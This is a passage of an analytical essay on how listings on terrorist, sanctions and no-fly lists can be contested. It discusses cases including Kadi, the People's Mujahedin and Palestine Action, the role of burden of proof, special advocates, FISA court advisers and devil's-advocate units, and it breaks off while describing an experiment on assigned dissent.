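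The British appeal ruling gave the EU judges substantive grounds to use. Three weeks after it, in December 2007, the Council renewed the listing and noted only that the Home Secretary wanted to appeal. The same court annulled this renewal in October 2008. By then the Council had based the listing on the French criminal investigation instead. The court annulled that decision too, on 4 December, one day after the hearing, because the Council had not shown the group the new information and had withheld some information from the court (European Court of Justice, 2008). The judges also found, as the European Court of Justice later recounted, that the French investigation and charges did not amount to a decision against the group itself. France appealed and lost in 2011, according to Agence Europe's *France's appeal against People's Mojahedin dismissed* (2011).

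Britain abstained when the listing was renewed in July 2008, even though its own courts had cleared the group. A Foreign Office minister told the House of Lords that governments had to vote "up or down" on the whole list, and that rejecting it would have left Europe with no listed terrorist organisations. In *People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran v Council of the European Union* (2008), the Court of First Instance found no objective evidence of such a rule. Council documents showed that governments reviewed entries one by one, and the Council said that keeping any entry required unanimity. If so, Britain alone could have ended the listing. The parliamentarians' victory required ministers to remove the group from Britain's list, but it did not require them to argue for its removal from the European one.

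In the United States, the group petitioned to be taken off the list on 15 July 2008, three weeks after Britain had removed it from its own. Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice refused 176 days later, just inside the 180-day limit, but said her department should review the listing again within two years. In July 2010 the D.C. Circuit sent the case back because the State Department had not let the group see and answer the unclassified evidence before the refusal. The government had declassified some material only during the court case, including an intelligence assessment that the group retained "a limited capability and the intent to use violence".

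The department then exchanged documents with the group for almost a year but made no decision. The 180-day limit did not directly apply to a decision that the court had sent back, and the group could not appeal without a new refusal. In *In re People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran* (2012), the D.C. Circuit called the delay of about 600 days "egregious". On 1 June it gave Secretary of State Hillary Clinton four months to grant or deny the petition, and said that it would otherwise set aside the listing, which had stayed in force during the delay. The court also said that it would treat a refusal with great deference.

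Clinton announced the removal on 21 September and signed it a week later. *U.S. Court Issues Writ of Mandamus, Effectively Removing Organization from Terror List*, a commentary from the American Society of International Law, credits the court's deadline. The deadline explains why a decision came that September, but it explains less well why the group was removed. The State Department cited the group's cooperation in closing its main base in Iraq, and the judges had set a four-month deadline partly so that the move could finish. The group also had unusual political support. The Charity & Security Network reported that several prominent politicians and former officials received money to speak against the listing, a campaign few listed parties could pay for. The reported payments led to a Treasury investigation.

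### Standing without notice

The People's Mujahedin at least knew it was on the lists, because governments published them, but publication can be a poor form of notice. The American Civil Liberties Union, a campaign group, points out in its *FTO Designation Briefer* that a notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, may be the only official notification a listed organisation receives. Not every group has a constitutional right to more. In *32 County Sovereignty Committee, et al. v. Department of State*, the D.C. Circuit held that two Irish republican groups could not claim the hearing rights it had recognised for two Iranian organisations in 2001, because the Irish groups had not shown a substantial connection with the United States.

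The US No Fly List, which bars people from boarding commercial flights to, from or within the country, is secret. Travellers usually discovered they were on it when an airline refused to let them board. From 2007, anyone who had trouble travelling could apply to the Department of Homeland Security's Traveler Redress Inquiry Program, but the reply gave no reasons and neither confirmed nor denied that the applicant was on the list. Applicants could not tell which allegation to answer or whether the department had already cleared them, which some could find out only by buying another ticket and going back to the airport.

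Thirteen American citizens and permanent residents, several of them military veterans, challenged the US government's procedure for disputing placement on the No Fly List in *Latif v. Holder*. In June 2014 a federal judge in Oregon, Anna Brown, ruled that the procedure violated their right to due process and ordered the government to create a better one. That October the government told seven of the thirteen that they were not on the list. Since 2015, citizens and permanent residents whom an airline has refused to board can apply to learn whether they are on it. If they are, they can ask for an unclassified summary of the reasons, which the government provides where it thinks it safely can. They may send a response, and the head of the Transportation Security Administration makes the final decision. Foreigners who are not permanent residents still cannot get confirmation of whether they are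 listed.

The new procedure helped people contest their own entries but did not open the listing criterion to challenge. The remaining plaintiffs argued that the standards for listing were unconstitutionally vague. In *Kashem v. Barr* (2019), a federal appeals court rejected that argument as applied to them and upheld the revised procedure in their cases.

Removing one person from a watchlist can protect the rest of the system from review. Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, said FBI agents told him during a trip to Sudan that he was on the No Fly List and offered to help get him off it if he became an informant on his mosque in Portland, Oregon. He refused and spent years abroad before returning in 2015. In 2016, while he was suing, the government took him off the list without explanation. It then argued that the courts should dismiss his case because he no longer had anything to complain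 about.

In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that Fikre's case could continue even though the government had taken him off the No Fly List and promised not to relist him on the information it then had. The promise was not enough, because he might be relisted if he did the same things again, such as attending a particular mosque. The Court did not decide whether the original listing was lawful, but its ruling makes it harder for an agency to avoid that question by removing people who challenge their listing.

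### Floods and abuse

Open petitioning can overwhelm the people who must answer. Between 2007 and 2010, campaign groups asked the US Fish and Wildlife Service to protect more than 1,200 species, almost as many as it had listed in the previous 30 years. Staff time went into meeting deadlines and fighting lawsuits over missed ones. Emily Puckett, Dylan Kesler and Noah Greenwald later studied more than 1,300 species that gained protection between 1973 and 2014, and found that getting it took a median of about 12 years, although by law it should take roughly two from the date of a petition.

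Petitions can be numerous and still have merit. *Citizen Involvement in the U.S. Endangered Species Act* (2012), by Berry Brosi and Eric Biber, compared species that outsiders had petitioned or sued over with species that the agency had chosen itself. The outsiders' species were on average at least as threatened. They were also more likely to conflict with development, which suggests that petitions raised cases officials had political reasons to avoid. A wrong decision on a petition to unban an armed group could get people killed, which makes such petitions different. But officials face the same political pressure there, and it probably has more effect where the evidence is secret.

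Under the Endangered Species Act, officials screen out weak petitions before doing a full study. Within 90 days, where practicable, they decide only whether a petition contains enough information to show that the change "may be warranted". If it does not, they can reject it. Rules adopted in 2016 limit each petition to one species, so campaigners cannot file a single document about hundreds. The rules also make it hard to reopen a question the agency has already reviewed unless there is new information.

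Sanctions lists use a new-evidence rule for the same purpose. The UN's Focal Point, an office that receives removal requests, returns a repeat request that adds nothing new. This places little burden on an honest petitioner. The American rule for terrorist organisations is harsher because it applies even to a first petition, in which the group must show that its circumstances have changed. That suits an organisation that has given up violence, like the People's Mujahedin, but it works badly for one that the government listed by mistake, because its circumstances may never have changed. Such a group can challenge the original listing in court, but only within 30 days of publication.

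Waiting periods are the crudest filter, because a fixed wait like the American two years holds back a group with strong new evidence just as long as a group with none. Britain has no such wait. The Proscribed Organisations Appeal Commission observed in 2007 that there appeared to be no limit on the number of applications or appeals, yet no flood of appeals followed. Access to Law's *Proscribed Organisations Appeal Commission*, an undated guide, mentions only one decided case, and the Tamil Tigers litigation came more than a decade after the People's Mujahedin won. This record gives little support to a fixed wait, though it doesn't prove that unlimited applications would be harmless everywhere, since banned groups have trouble paying lawyers and their supporters risk arrest. A better rule would let a listed party return at any time with significant new evidence, and make it wait only if it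 has none.

Any filter on petitions can itself lock in a definition if the designator applies it without supervision. In 1972, American officials screened out the first petition to reschedule cannabis by refusing to accept it, and a court had to make them consider it. The Endangered Species Act guards against this by letting petitioners challenge in court a rejection made at the 90-day stage. Officials can still reject a weak petition quickly, but they have to give reasons that a judge can check.

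Safeguards against floods of petitions are less necessary for challenges to a criterion than for challenges to individual entries. A thousand people who object to the same definition can receive the same answer, but a thousand people on a secret list each need someone to review their file. Yet under the law on terrorist lists, people who contest an entry have the strongest rights to an answer, while critics of the criterion have to lobby the legislature.

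## Who must prove that the threat is real

When a listed party's case is reviewed, the evidence may support either side. The outcome then depends on who bears the burden of proof, what standard of proof applies, and how much deference reviewers give to the designator's judgement. Even a designator that formally bears the burden will win most close cases if judges accept its view of the danger.

### A list of 1,000 entries

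Suppose a list has 1,000 entries, of which 800 are right and 200 are wrong, and the evidence is conclusive for only half of each group. It confirms 400 of the right entries and exposes 100 of the wrong ones. Of the 500 entries left unclear, 400 are right and 100 are wrong.

If the listed party must disprove the threat, all the unclear entries stay on the list, including the 100 wrong ones. If the designator must prove the threat conclusively, all the unclear entries come off. The list then has no wrong entries, but it is missing 400 that belonged on it.

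Intermediate standards separate the stronger unclear cases from the weaker ones. Suppose that 300 of the 500 entries each have a 95 percent chance of being right, another 100 have a 70 percent chance, and the last 100 have a 45 percent chance. On average, there are still 400 right entries and 100 wrong ones. The table shows the results under five rules, with illustrative percentages for the legal phrases. Mistakes are wrong entries that stay plus right entries that are removed.

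| What the designator must show | Right entries kept | Wrong entries kept | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the listed party must disprove the threat) | 800 | 100 | 100 |
| Reasonable suspicion (a 30 percent chance) | 800 | 100 | 100 |
| More likely than not (over 50 percent) | 755 | 45 | 90 |
| Clear and convincing evidence (90 percent) | 685 | 15 | 130 |
| Conclusive proof | 400 | 0 | 400 |

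The first two rows are identical, so moving the burden of proof to the designator has no effect here if the standard is low enough. Higher standards remove more wrong entries, but they lose more and more right entries for each wrong one removed. Raising the standard from reasonable suspicion to "more likely than not" removes 55 wrong entries and loses 45 right ones. Raising it from clear and convincing evidence to conclusive proof removes the last 15 wrong entries but loses another 285 right ones.

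The best standard depends on how much harm each mistake does. If both mistakes are equally harmful, "more likely than not" gives the best result. If removing a dangerous group from the list does ten times as much harm as listing a harmless one, all 500 unclear entries should stay. Heavier penalties for listed parties and their supporters make a wrongful listing more harmful, which is a reason to demand more proof.

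Designators have compromised on the burden of proof in different ways. The UN Ombudsperson, who reviews one of the sanctions lists, looks for a "reasonable and credible" basis for an entry. European law treats the largest AI models as risky unless the developer shows otherwise.

The burden of proof also affects how much evidence the parties collect, which the example treats as fixed. A designator that must prove its case has a reason to investigate, and it usually has police and intelligence services to do so. A listed party can rarely prove that it has no secret plans. Both are reasons to put the burden on the designator, even if the standard of proof is modest.

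No standard of proof can correct a bad criterion, however. In this example, an entry is "right" if it meets the criterion. If the criterion is too broad, some of the 800 right entries may be harmless, and they will stay on the list even if the standard requires conclusive proof that they meet the criterion.

### One proven reason in Europe

Cases brought by Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, did much to shape European law on the burden of proof. In October 2001 a UN Security Council committee put him on its list of people linked to al-Qaeda and the Taliban, and the EU froze his funds within days. Neither showed him any evidence. In *Kadi I* (2008), the EU's Court of Justice held that EU judges must in principle fully review such a freeze, even when the EU is carrying out a Security Council decision. It annulled the freeze as it applied to Kadi because the EU had given him no chance to answer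 the case against him, but kept it in force for up to three months so that the EU could correct the procedure.

After Kadi won in court, the European Commission obtained a short summary of reasons from the UN committee, sent it to him, considered his comments and listed him again. A lower EU court annulled the new listing in 2010. The Commission, the Council and Britain appealed, arguing that judges should examine the reasons less closely when the Security Council had chosen the name.

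In *Kadi II* (2013), the Court of Justice held that when a person contests the reasons for being put on a sanctions list, the EU authority must show that those reasons are well founded, and the person does not have to prove the opposite. The authority must substantiate at least one reason that is specific and serious enough to justify the listing by itself, but it does not have to produce all its evidence or prove every allegation.

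The UN committee had alleged, among other things, that Kadi was a shareholder in a Bosnian bank where people might have planned an attack on an American facility in Saudi Arabia. The judges found every allegation either too vague or unsupported by evidence in light of his detailed answers. The ruling changed little for Kadi, since the UN and the EU had already taken him off their lists in October 2012.

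The one-reason rule encourages designators to include weak allegations. If a designator gives five independent reasons, each with a 30 percent chance of surviving review, the chance that at least one survives is 83 percent. The rule still protects people like Kadi, against whom the authorities cannot substantiate any allegation.

The evidence that first justified a listing may go out of date. The Court of Justice addressed this in July 2017 in two cases about the EU list that had once included the People's Mujahedin. In 2014 a lower court had annulled the listings of the Tamil Tigers and of Hamas, the Palestinian armed movement, because the Council had relied on press and internet reports about their recent conduct.

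In *Council v LTTE* and *Council v Hamas*, the Court of Justice held that the Council needs a decision by a national authority to add a group to the EU terrorist list, but does not need a new one to keep the group listed. Recent press reports can be enough for that. But if a long time has passed or circumstances have changed, the Council cannot rely only on the old national decision still being in force. It must show that the risk continues and, if the group disputes the newer facts, establish them.

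The annulment of the Tamil Tigers' listing stood because the Council had not adequately explained why they remained a risk after Sri Lanka's army defeated them in 2009. The Council kept renewing the listing, though, and later persuaded EU judges to uphold it. The court sent the Hamas case back to the lower court, where Hamas lost in 2018.

Under these rulings, the designator must keep finding reasons for an old entry, which becomes a problem as time passes. The American law on terrorist organisations instead requires a petitioning group to show that its circumstances have changed, so the passage of time mostly helps the designator.

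### What American courts will not review

American judges ask much less of the secretary of state. They set aside a finding that a group is foreign or engages in terrorism only if it lacks "substantial support" in the record or in classified information. In *People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran v. United States Department of State* (1999), which also covered the Tamil Tigers, the D.C. Circuit accepted that the secretary could rely on press stories, third-hand accounts and other hearsay. The judges declined to decide whether the material was true. They upheld both listings because the secretary had enough information to reach her conclusions.

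The D.C. Circuit would not review the finding of a threat to American nationals or national security, which the statute defines to include foreign relations and economic interests. It relied on a 1948 decision about airline routes, in which the Supreme Court said that judges have "neither aptitude, facilities nor responsibility" for foreign policy decisions.

Courts cannot review this finding, which turns a foreign armed group into a threat to the United States, so the government does not have to prove the core of the definition. Even a group with evidence that it endangers no American interest could not challenge the finding before a judge. Congress can revoke a listing by passing a law, but a small or unpopular group is unlikely to persuade it to do so.

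Judges have good reason to show some restraint, because whether a distant conflict harms American interests depends partly on alliances and diplomatic plans they know little about. But a court could leave those policy choices alone and still ask whether the secretary had any evidence of a threat. The European cases show that judges can require one substantiated reason without taking over foreign policy.

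### Palestine Action

The British courts disagreed over how much to defer in the case of Palestine Action, which Huda Ammori co-founded in 2020. The group wanted to close the British operations of Elbit Systems, an Israeli defence company, and also targeted banks, insurers and landlords that it linked to Elbit. According to the High Court's *R(Ammori) v SSHD* (2026), police counted 385 actions, many of which damaged property. The group's "Underground Manual" encouraged readers to form secret cells and recommended sledgehammers.

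Government analysts classed three of the 385 actions as terrorism: attacks on defence companies' sites in Glasgow in 2022 and in Kent and Bristol in 2024. They did so because British law counts serious damage to property as terrorism if it advances a political cause and is meant to influence the government or intimidate part of the public. They also reported that an attacker in Bristol had struck a police officer with a sledgehammer, causing a serious back injury.

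In March 2025 a panel of officials and police unanimously concluded that the case favoured a ban. On 20 June three activists broke into the air force base at Brize Norton and damaged two military aircraft. Yvette Cooper, then Home Secretary, confirmed her decision to ban the group that day, and the ban took effect on 5 July after votes in both houses of Parliament.

Ammori never disputed that the group was "concerned in terrorism" as the Terrorism Act defines it. The Act lets the Home Secretary ban such a group but does not require it, so the argument was about whether her decision to ban it was lawful. In February 2026 three High Court judges ruled that it was not, for two reasons.

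The first was the Home Secretary's published policy. It lists five factors for deciding whether to ban a group that meets the legal test, including the nature and scale of the group's activities and the threat it poses to Britain, and lets ministers consider others. The High Court thought the policy existed to limit the power, so that ministers would not ban every group that met the test. On this reading, the "activities" that counted were acts of terrorism, and any other factor had to help explain why this particular group needed a ban. Officials had stressed that a ban would give the police extra powers against Palestine Action. The judges replied that a ban on any group would do the same, so this could not be a reason for choosing one group over another.

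The second reason was that the ban was disproportionate. A government that restricts free speech or assembly must show that its aim is important enough, that the measure serves the aim, that no less intrusive measure would do, and that the measure strikes a fair balance between individual rights and the public interest. The High Court rejected Ammori's description of the group as a non-violent protest group and agreed that other measures, such as injunctions, would not work as well, but it found that the ban did not strike a fair balance. Very few of the group's actions were terrorism, and prosecutors could already charge the people responsible with serious crimes such as aggravated burglary, which carries a maximum sentence of life in prison. The judges gave the Home Secretary "some latitude" but concluded that the group's terrorism had "not yet reached the level, scale and persistence"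 that would justify a ban.

Supporting Palestine Action remained illegal after the challenge to its ban succeeded. The High Court's order of 25 February in *Huda Ammori -v- Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026) quashed the ban but suspended the effect of that decision until the government's appeal was over. By the date of the order, police had arrested more than 2,000 people at protests since the ban, most of them for holding signs declaring support for the group. By June, the criminal courts had more than 700 cases pending.

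On 15 June 2026, five Court of Appeal judges overturned the High Court's ruling and upheld the ban (*Ammori v SSHD*, 2026). They read the policy as a guide for the public to some relevant factors, not as a limit on the Home Secretary's choice. She could therefore consider the practical advantages of a ban, which differ between groups. A ban achieves little, for example, if nearly all of a group's members live abroad. She could also consider everything the group did, including recruitment and fundraising, because she had to assess the risk of future terrorism.

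The Court of Appeal judged proportionality afresh. It confirmed that the Home Secretary bore the burden on all four points, but said that "some latitude" seriously understated the respect due to her judgement on national security. The judges reasoned that a ban can disrupt a secret network before it acts, whereas prosecutions usually follow a crime. They accepted that some people would avoid lawful pro-Palestinian protest for fear of arrest, and that it was unusual to ban a group whose main aim was to damage property. But they thought the group's secrecy, its escalating attacks and the risk of injury outweighed these concerns.

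The Court of Appeal conceded that the decision to ban Palestine Action "may have been borderline" but held that this did not reduce the Home Secretary's latitude. The side that bears the burden of proof is supposed to lose borderline cases. The Home Secretary formally had to justify the ban, but because of this latitude, the doubt counted against Ammori, who challenged it. The Solicitors Journal's *Court of Appeal overturns Palestine Action proscription ruling* also concludes that strong deference now applies even to borderline national security decisions.

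The High Court read the policy as a second, narrower criterion that ministers had set for themselves and that any banned group could hold them to. The Court of Appeal removed that protection for every group. The People's Mujahedin case had narrowed how ministers could read the Act for all groups, so a challenge to one group's ban can make a criterion either broader or narrower for the others.

Ammori also argued that the government should have let Palestine Action respond before banning it. The Court of Appeal refused to reopen that question, partly because the Act provides a procedure for removing a group later. But in October 2025 it had held that this procedure is mainly for groups whose circumstances have changed, and is not meant for contesting the original ban. A group therefore has no right to be heard before it is banned, and afterwards must persuade a court that defers to the minister.

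The Supreme Court heard Ammori's appeal in early November 2026 and reserved its judgment, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Supreme Court defers verdict on Palestine Action ban appeal* (2026). Her lawyers again stressed that only three of the 385 actions counted as terrorism. The government answered that serious property damage can count as terrorism even if nobody intends to endanger life. Two Jewish organisations, the Community Security Trust and the Jewish Leadership Council, told the court that Palestine Action had attacked Jewish charities and businesses. Another, the Jewish Bloc, said it was a fallacy that the group targeted the Jewish community. Police had made more than 3,000 arrests since the ban, and they arrested 27 more people outside the court on the first day of the hearing.

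### How far judges should defer

The case for deferring to security officials starts with a distinction Lord Hoffmann drew in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v Rehman* (2001), a deportation case, between proving that something happened and estimating future danger. A court can ask whether a man probably planted a bomb, but that test makes less sense for a future attack, because even a 10 percent chance of a massacre may justify action. Security officials make such estimates as part of their job, often from intelligence they cannot publish.

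Hoffmann also argued that because the public has to live with the results if a decision about danger goes badly, such decisions should be made by "persons whom the people have elected and whom they can remove". The Court of Appeal likewise relied on the Home Secretary's expertise and accountability.

Both grounds for deference have weaknesses in the case of Palestine Action. Counter-terrorism police supplied evidence to the panel that considered the ban, had representatives on it, and stood to gain new powers from the ban. This is a reason to test their evidence, though it does not make it false. Amnesty International and Liberty, a civil liberties group, argued that the ban deserved less deference because Parliament had examined it so little. The court answered that the quality of parliamentary scrutiny does not affect the minister's expertise. This is true, but the quality of scrutiny does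 affect her accountability, especially when a single vote covers three organisations.

Green, in *What the Palestine Action appeal decision tells us about terrorism law*, objects that a broad law now comes with broad ministerial powers. Either would do less harm without the other, because courts could closely check how ministers use a broad law, and a narrow law would limit what ministers could do with broad powers.

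Deference also makes forecasts hard to correct. In March 2025 analysts predicted that Palestine Action would commit another act of terrorism by property damage within 12 months. Once the ban was in force, nobody could find out what the group would have done without it.

Courts have also made serious factual errors by deferring to the government. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the US Supreme Court accepted the army's judgement that military necessity justified excluding people of Japanese ancestry from the West Coast. Forty years later a federal judge overturned Fred Korematsu's conviction for refusing to leave, because the government had withheld information that undermined its claims. If the Court had demanded proof of those claims in 1944, it might have exposed the flaws in them while the people affected were still in camps.

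A sensible compromise is to treat facts and forecasts differently. The designator should have to prove what a listed party has done, to at least the "more likely than not" standard, and judges could then defer somewhat to its estimate of what may happen next. They should defer less as the evidence ages, as the 2017 European rulings suggest. This rule would have helped Kadi, against whom the authorities could prove nothing. It would have helped Ammori much less, because the two sides mainly disagreed about whether three attacks and the risk of more were serious enough to justify a ban.

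Challenging the criterion itself is harder. The High Court said that a rule made by legislation survives a human rights challenge if officials can apply it proportionately in "all or almost all cases". The Home Secretary wanted a similarly lenient approach to the ban, but the judges refused because the ban was a decision about one organisation. Ammori did not challenge the Act. A UN expert argued that other countries define terrorism more narrowly, but this could not help her because the Home Secretary had to apply Parliament's definition. Even if a court finds that an Act of Parliament breaches human rights, it can only declare the conflict, and the Act stays in force until Parliament or ministers change it.

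## Compulsory adversarial review

Listed parties often cannot answer the case against them because part of it is secret, and many never bring a challenge. Compulsory adversarial review addresses both problems by requiring someone to argue against a designation, whether or not the listed party can appear. The UN Ombudsperson, by contrast, weighs both sides and recommends an outcome.

For centuries from 1587, the Catholic Church required an official called the Promoter of the Faith, popularly known as the devil's advocate, to make the case against each proposed saint. JUSTICE, a British legal charity, lists him in its 2009 report *Secret Evidence* among the forerunners of the special advocates who now appear in British courts. Modern versions differ in who picks the opponent and how much the opponent can find out.

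| Opponent | Who appoints | What the opponent sees | Whom the opponent may consult |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK special advocate | The Attorney General | The secret evidence the government relies on, and any it finds that helps the other side | The excluded party, but only with permission after reading the secret evidence |
| Canadian special advocate | The judge, from a government list | The government's whole file | The excluded party, but only with the judge's permission after reading the secret evidence |
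| US surveillance-court adviser | The court, from its own pool | The application and whatever else the court finds relevant | Other advisers, if the court allows it; there is no client |
| Team B (1976) | The director of the CIA | The CIA's secret intelligence | CIA analysts |
| Israeli devil's advocate unit | Military intelligence | The intelligence its colleagues use | Analysts and senior decision-makers |

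### Special advocates

Until 1997 a panel of three advisers reviewed British decisions to remove people on national security grounds, and ministers could ignore its advice. The European Court of Human Rights found this inadequate in *Chahal v United Kingdom* (1996). It pointed to Canada, where a security-cleared lawyer could test secret evidence for a person who had to leave the hearing. Parliament responded by borrowing the Canadian idea and creating the Special Immigration Appeals Commission (SIAC), which hears cases about deportation and loss of citizenship. Challenges to bans on organisations use a similar procedure. As the Bingham Centre describes it, a closed case runs roughly like this:

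1. The government gives the excluded party an open version of its case, which may contain little more than a reference to national security.
2. The Attorney General, the government's chief legal adviser, appoints a special advocate, who asks the excluded party about anything that might matter.
3. The special advocate reads the secret evidence, and from then on needs permission to discuss the case with the excluded party.
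4. The special advocate presses the government to release more of the evidence, in full or in summary, and the judge settles disputes.
5. In a closed hearing, the special advocate challenges whatever remains secret.

The limit on contact is the main weakness. Before reading the secret evidence, an advocate may spend days asking someone about years of their life without knowing which week matters. After reading it, the advocate may learn that the security services attach great weight to one meeting, but cannot ask whether the person was there without permission. Advocates often hesitate to request permission because the question could show the government how they plan to argue. A separate team of government lawyers can clear these messages to avoid that, but clearance often takes weeks or months. Canadian advocates can ask a judge for permission without the government present, a safeguard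 that Britain did not copy.

A special advocate is therefore better at finding contradictions in the government's file than at finding innocent explanations. In the case MK, the government had used the same intelligence to support opposing claims in two appeals, and SIAC found out only because the same advocate happened to be working on both. The government later introduced "tainting" checks, which can exclude advocates who have already seen related material, in case they accidentally reveal it. In effect, the department that owns the information decides who is tainted, even though it is a party to the case. These checks could stop an advocate from noticing a contradiction like the one in MK.

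In SIAC's open judgments from 2003 to 2017, the excluded party won 21 of 107 cases. About ten of those wins, or nearly one in ten of all the cases, rested at least partly on secret evidence that the winner had never seen. Nobody can tell how many of the 86 losses were mistakes. In a 2021 case about a refused application for citizenship, SIAC said that a special advocate could reduce the unfairness only "to some extent".

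Advocates also depend on what the government shows them. *Secretary of State for the Home Department v Special Immigration Appeals Commission*, Counsel magazine's digest of a 2015 judgment, reports that the government must hand over the material that the author of a security assessment used to justify its conclusions. Government lawyers also look for secret material that might help the other side, but they may not know enough about that side's case to recognise it. Canada avoids this problem by giving the advocate the whole file.

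Canada also comes closer than SIAC to making the review compulsory. When ministers sign a security certificate, which declares a non-citizen inadmissible on security grounds, they must refer it to the Federal Court. The judge must appoint a special advocate even if the non-citizen does nothing. In SIAC, somebody has to bring a case first.

Canada introduced this rule in 2008, after its Supreme Court struck down the earlier procedure in *Charkaoui v Canada* (2007). In 2009 a judge ordered the government to disclose more of its evidence against Adil Charkaoui, a Moroccan-born resident of Montreal. Ministers withdrew the evidence instead, and the certificate failed.

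### Advisers to the US surveillance court

Unlike special advocates, who argue about one person or group at a time, their American counterparts mostly argue about rules. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which Congress created in 1978, approves national security surveillance and usually hears only from the government. To monitor an individual, the government must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. After 2001 the court also began approving whole programmes, in which officials choose the targets themselves. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that the court had let the government collect Americans' phone records in bulk.

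*Amici Curiae in the FISA Courts* (Patel and Koreh, 2022) describes how ambitious plans for an opponent to the government in the FISA court became a narrower rule. Under the USA Freedom Act of 2015, the court must appoint an outside adviser, or amicus curiae, when a case raises a new or significant question of law, unless it finds the appointment inappropriate. Advisers may argue for privacy and civil liberties, but they may also just explain the technology.

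The court and its appeal court used outside advisers only twice in the 35 years before Snowden's disclosures. In about five years under the new law, they made 17 appointments in 13 cases. But Patel and Koreh also found three published decisions that seemed to call for an adviser and had none. They found no published case in which an adviser advised on a request to monitor an individual. John Cline, a defence lawyer, resigned from the pool of advisers after more than two years without being given a case.

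Patel and Koreh call the overall record "mixed at best". Judges usually sided with the government and ordered changes only when there was overwhelming evidence that agencies had broken the rules. In 2018, for example, the court agreed with three advisers that the FBI was not properly recording its searches for information about Americans, and the government lost its appeal the next year. Even when advisers lose, judges have to address their arguments, often in rulings that the public can later read.

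In 2024, Congress began requiring the court to appoint at least one adviser for its yearly review of Section 702, a programme for monitoring foreigners abroad, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). The court can decline if an appointment would be inappropriate or cause undue delay, and it must normally rule within 60 days. Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute, objected that the same law also limited the issues advisers may address and favoured former government staff.

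The 2024 law also widened the definition of foreign intelligence to include the international drug trade, and the government asked to use Section 702 to collect intelligence on it. According to ODNI, the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies, the court appointed advisers to assess the government's interpretation of the statute. The court approved the new category in April 2025. The targets could not have raised the question because they would not have known about the surveillance. Advisers can therefore examine a criterion even when no one has petitioned, but they can contest only the government's interpretation of it, not the words Congress chose.

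The size of the programme is a good reason to concentrate on rules. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Surveillance Authorities* (2026) estimates that Section 702 had 349,823 targets in 2025, far too many for each to have an opponent. But the government also had about 606 targets under individual court orders that year, and it would be feasible to provide an opponent for each of those.

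Those cases may need adversarial review. In 2024, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts counted 352 applications outside Section 702. The court approved 267 as proposed, modified 69, denied 15 in part and denied none in full. Full denials would have included any application the government withdrew because a judge was going to refuse it. Officials may have submitted only strong applications, but judges who hear one side will also find fewer reasons to refuse. Still, in January 2025 the court rejected a surveillance technique that did not meet the law's requirements (ODNI, 2025).

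Advisers cannot appeal. The Congressional Research Service doubts that Congress could give them that right, because the Constitution requires anyone who appeals to have suffered an injury. A ruling for the government is therefore usually final, but one that sides with an adviser may be overturned on appeal.

The same few people also do much of the work. Five advisers filled all seven appointments in 2024, and in January 2025 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2025) gave its yearly review to two who were already working on another review for the same judge. Experienced advisers know the system well, but an adviser who relies on the court for the next appointment may be reluctant to annoy it. One way to reduce that dependence is to have the Senate put forward candidates, as Roy (2026), a Republican congressman, proposed in *Amendment to H.R. 8035*.

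Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but surveillance can continue under existing orders until they expire, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. The court can still appoint advisers in other cases, but it will have no new yearly reviews unless Congress revives the programme. Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026) reports that two senior Democrats were pressing for a revival in November.

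### Rival teams in intelligence

Intelligence analysts judge how dangerous an adversary is long before a court sees the evidence, so some agencies have made challenges to their analysts' conclusions part of their own process. In the mid-1970s a board of outside advisers to President Ford thought the CIA was underestimating the Soviet Union. William Colby, the agency's director, resisted an outside review, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, approved one in 1976. Three panels of outsiders, together known as Team B, examined the same secret intelligence as the CIA's analysts. The best-known panel, under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet strategic aims.

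Pipes's panel attacked the CIA's criterion as well as its conclusions. It argued that analysts had counted weapons and assumed that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war much as Americans did, when they should have studied Soviet doctrine and history. In the panel's view, these showed that Moscow wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war.

The challenge was reasonable, and the CIA had underestimated Soviet missile building in the 1960s. But the panel's own forecasts were poor. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was 235, according to Anne Hessing Cahn's 1993 article *Team B: The Trillion-Dollar Experiment*. The panel also found no sign of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines without sound, yet suggested that one might already be in use, and by that reasoning no evidence could lower its estimate of a threat.

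Members of the panel sincerely disagreed with the CIA, but they all thought it was underestimating the Soviet threat. The Senate's intelligence committee complained in 1978 that the panel represented only one segment of opinion. Nobody appointed a panel to argue that the CIA was exaggerating the threat, although that correction would have been more useful. In 1989 an internal CIA review found that the agency had repeatedly overestimated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its nuclear forces.

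Israeli military intelligence created its devil's advocate unit after making the opposite mistake. In 1973 it was so sure that Egypt was not ready for war that it explained away signs of the attack that Egypt and Syria launched that October. The small unit argues against the service's own assessments. Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of the service's research division, described the unit in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007). Its staff are experienced officers whom other analysts respect, and they also write about dangers that nobody else thinks likely. Their papers go directly to the head of military intelligence and other senior decision-makers, so the analysts they criticise cannot block them.

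The unit did not prevent the service from failing again on 7 October 2023, when Hamas attacked from Gaza. Any permanent opponent's objections can become a ritual. If a unit objects to every assessment, right or wrong, readers learn nothing from the objection itself. They have to study its reasons, and busy officials may stop doing so.

### Experiments on assigned dissent

Researchers have tested whether people who disagree on instruction improve a group's decisions. David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan (1986) had 120 MBA students analyse a business case in groups of four, using one of three methods:

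- **Devil's advocacy.** Half the group wrote a recommendation and the other half criticised it.
- **Dialectical inquiry.** The other half also had to develop a rival plan from opposite assumptions.
- **Consensus.** The whole group discussed the case until it agreed.

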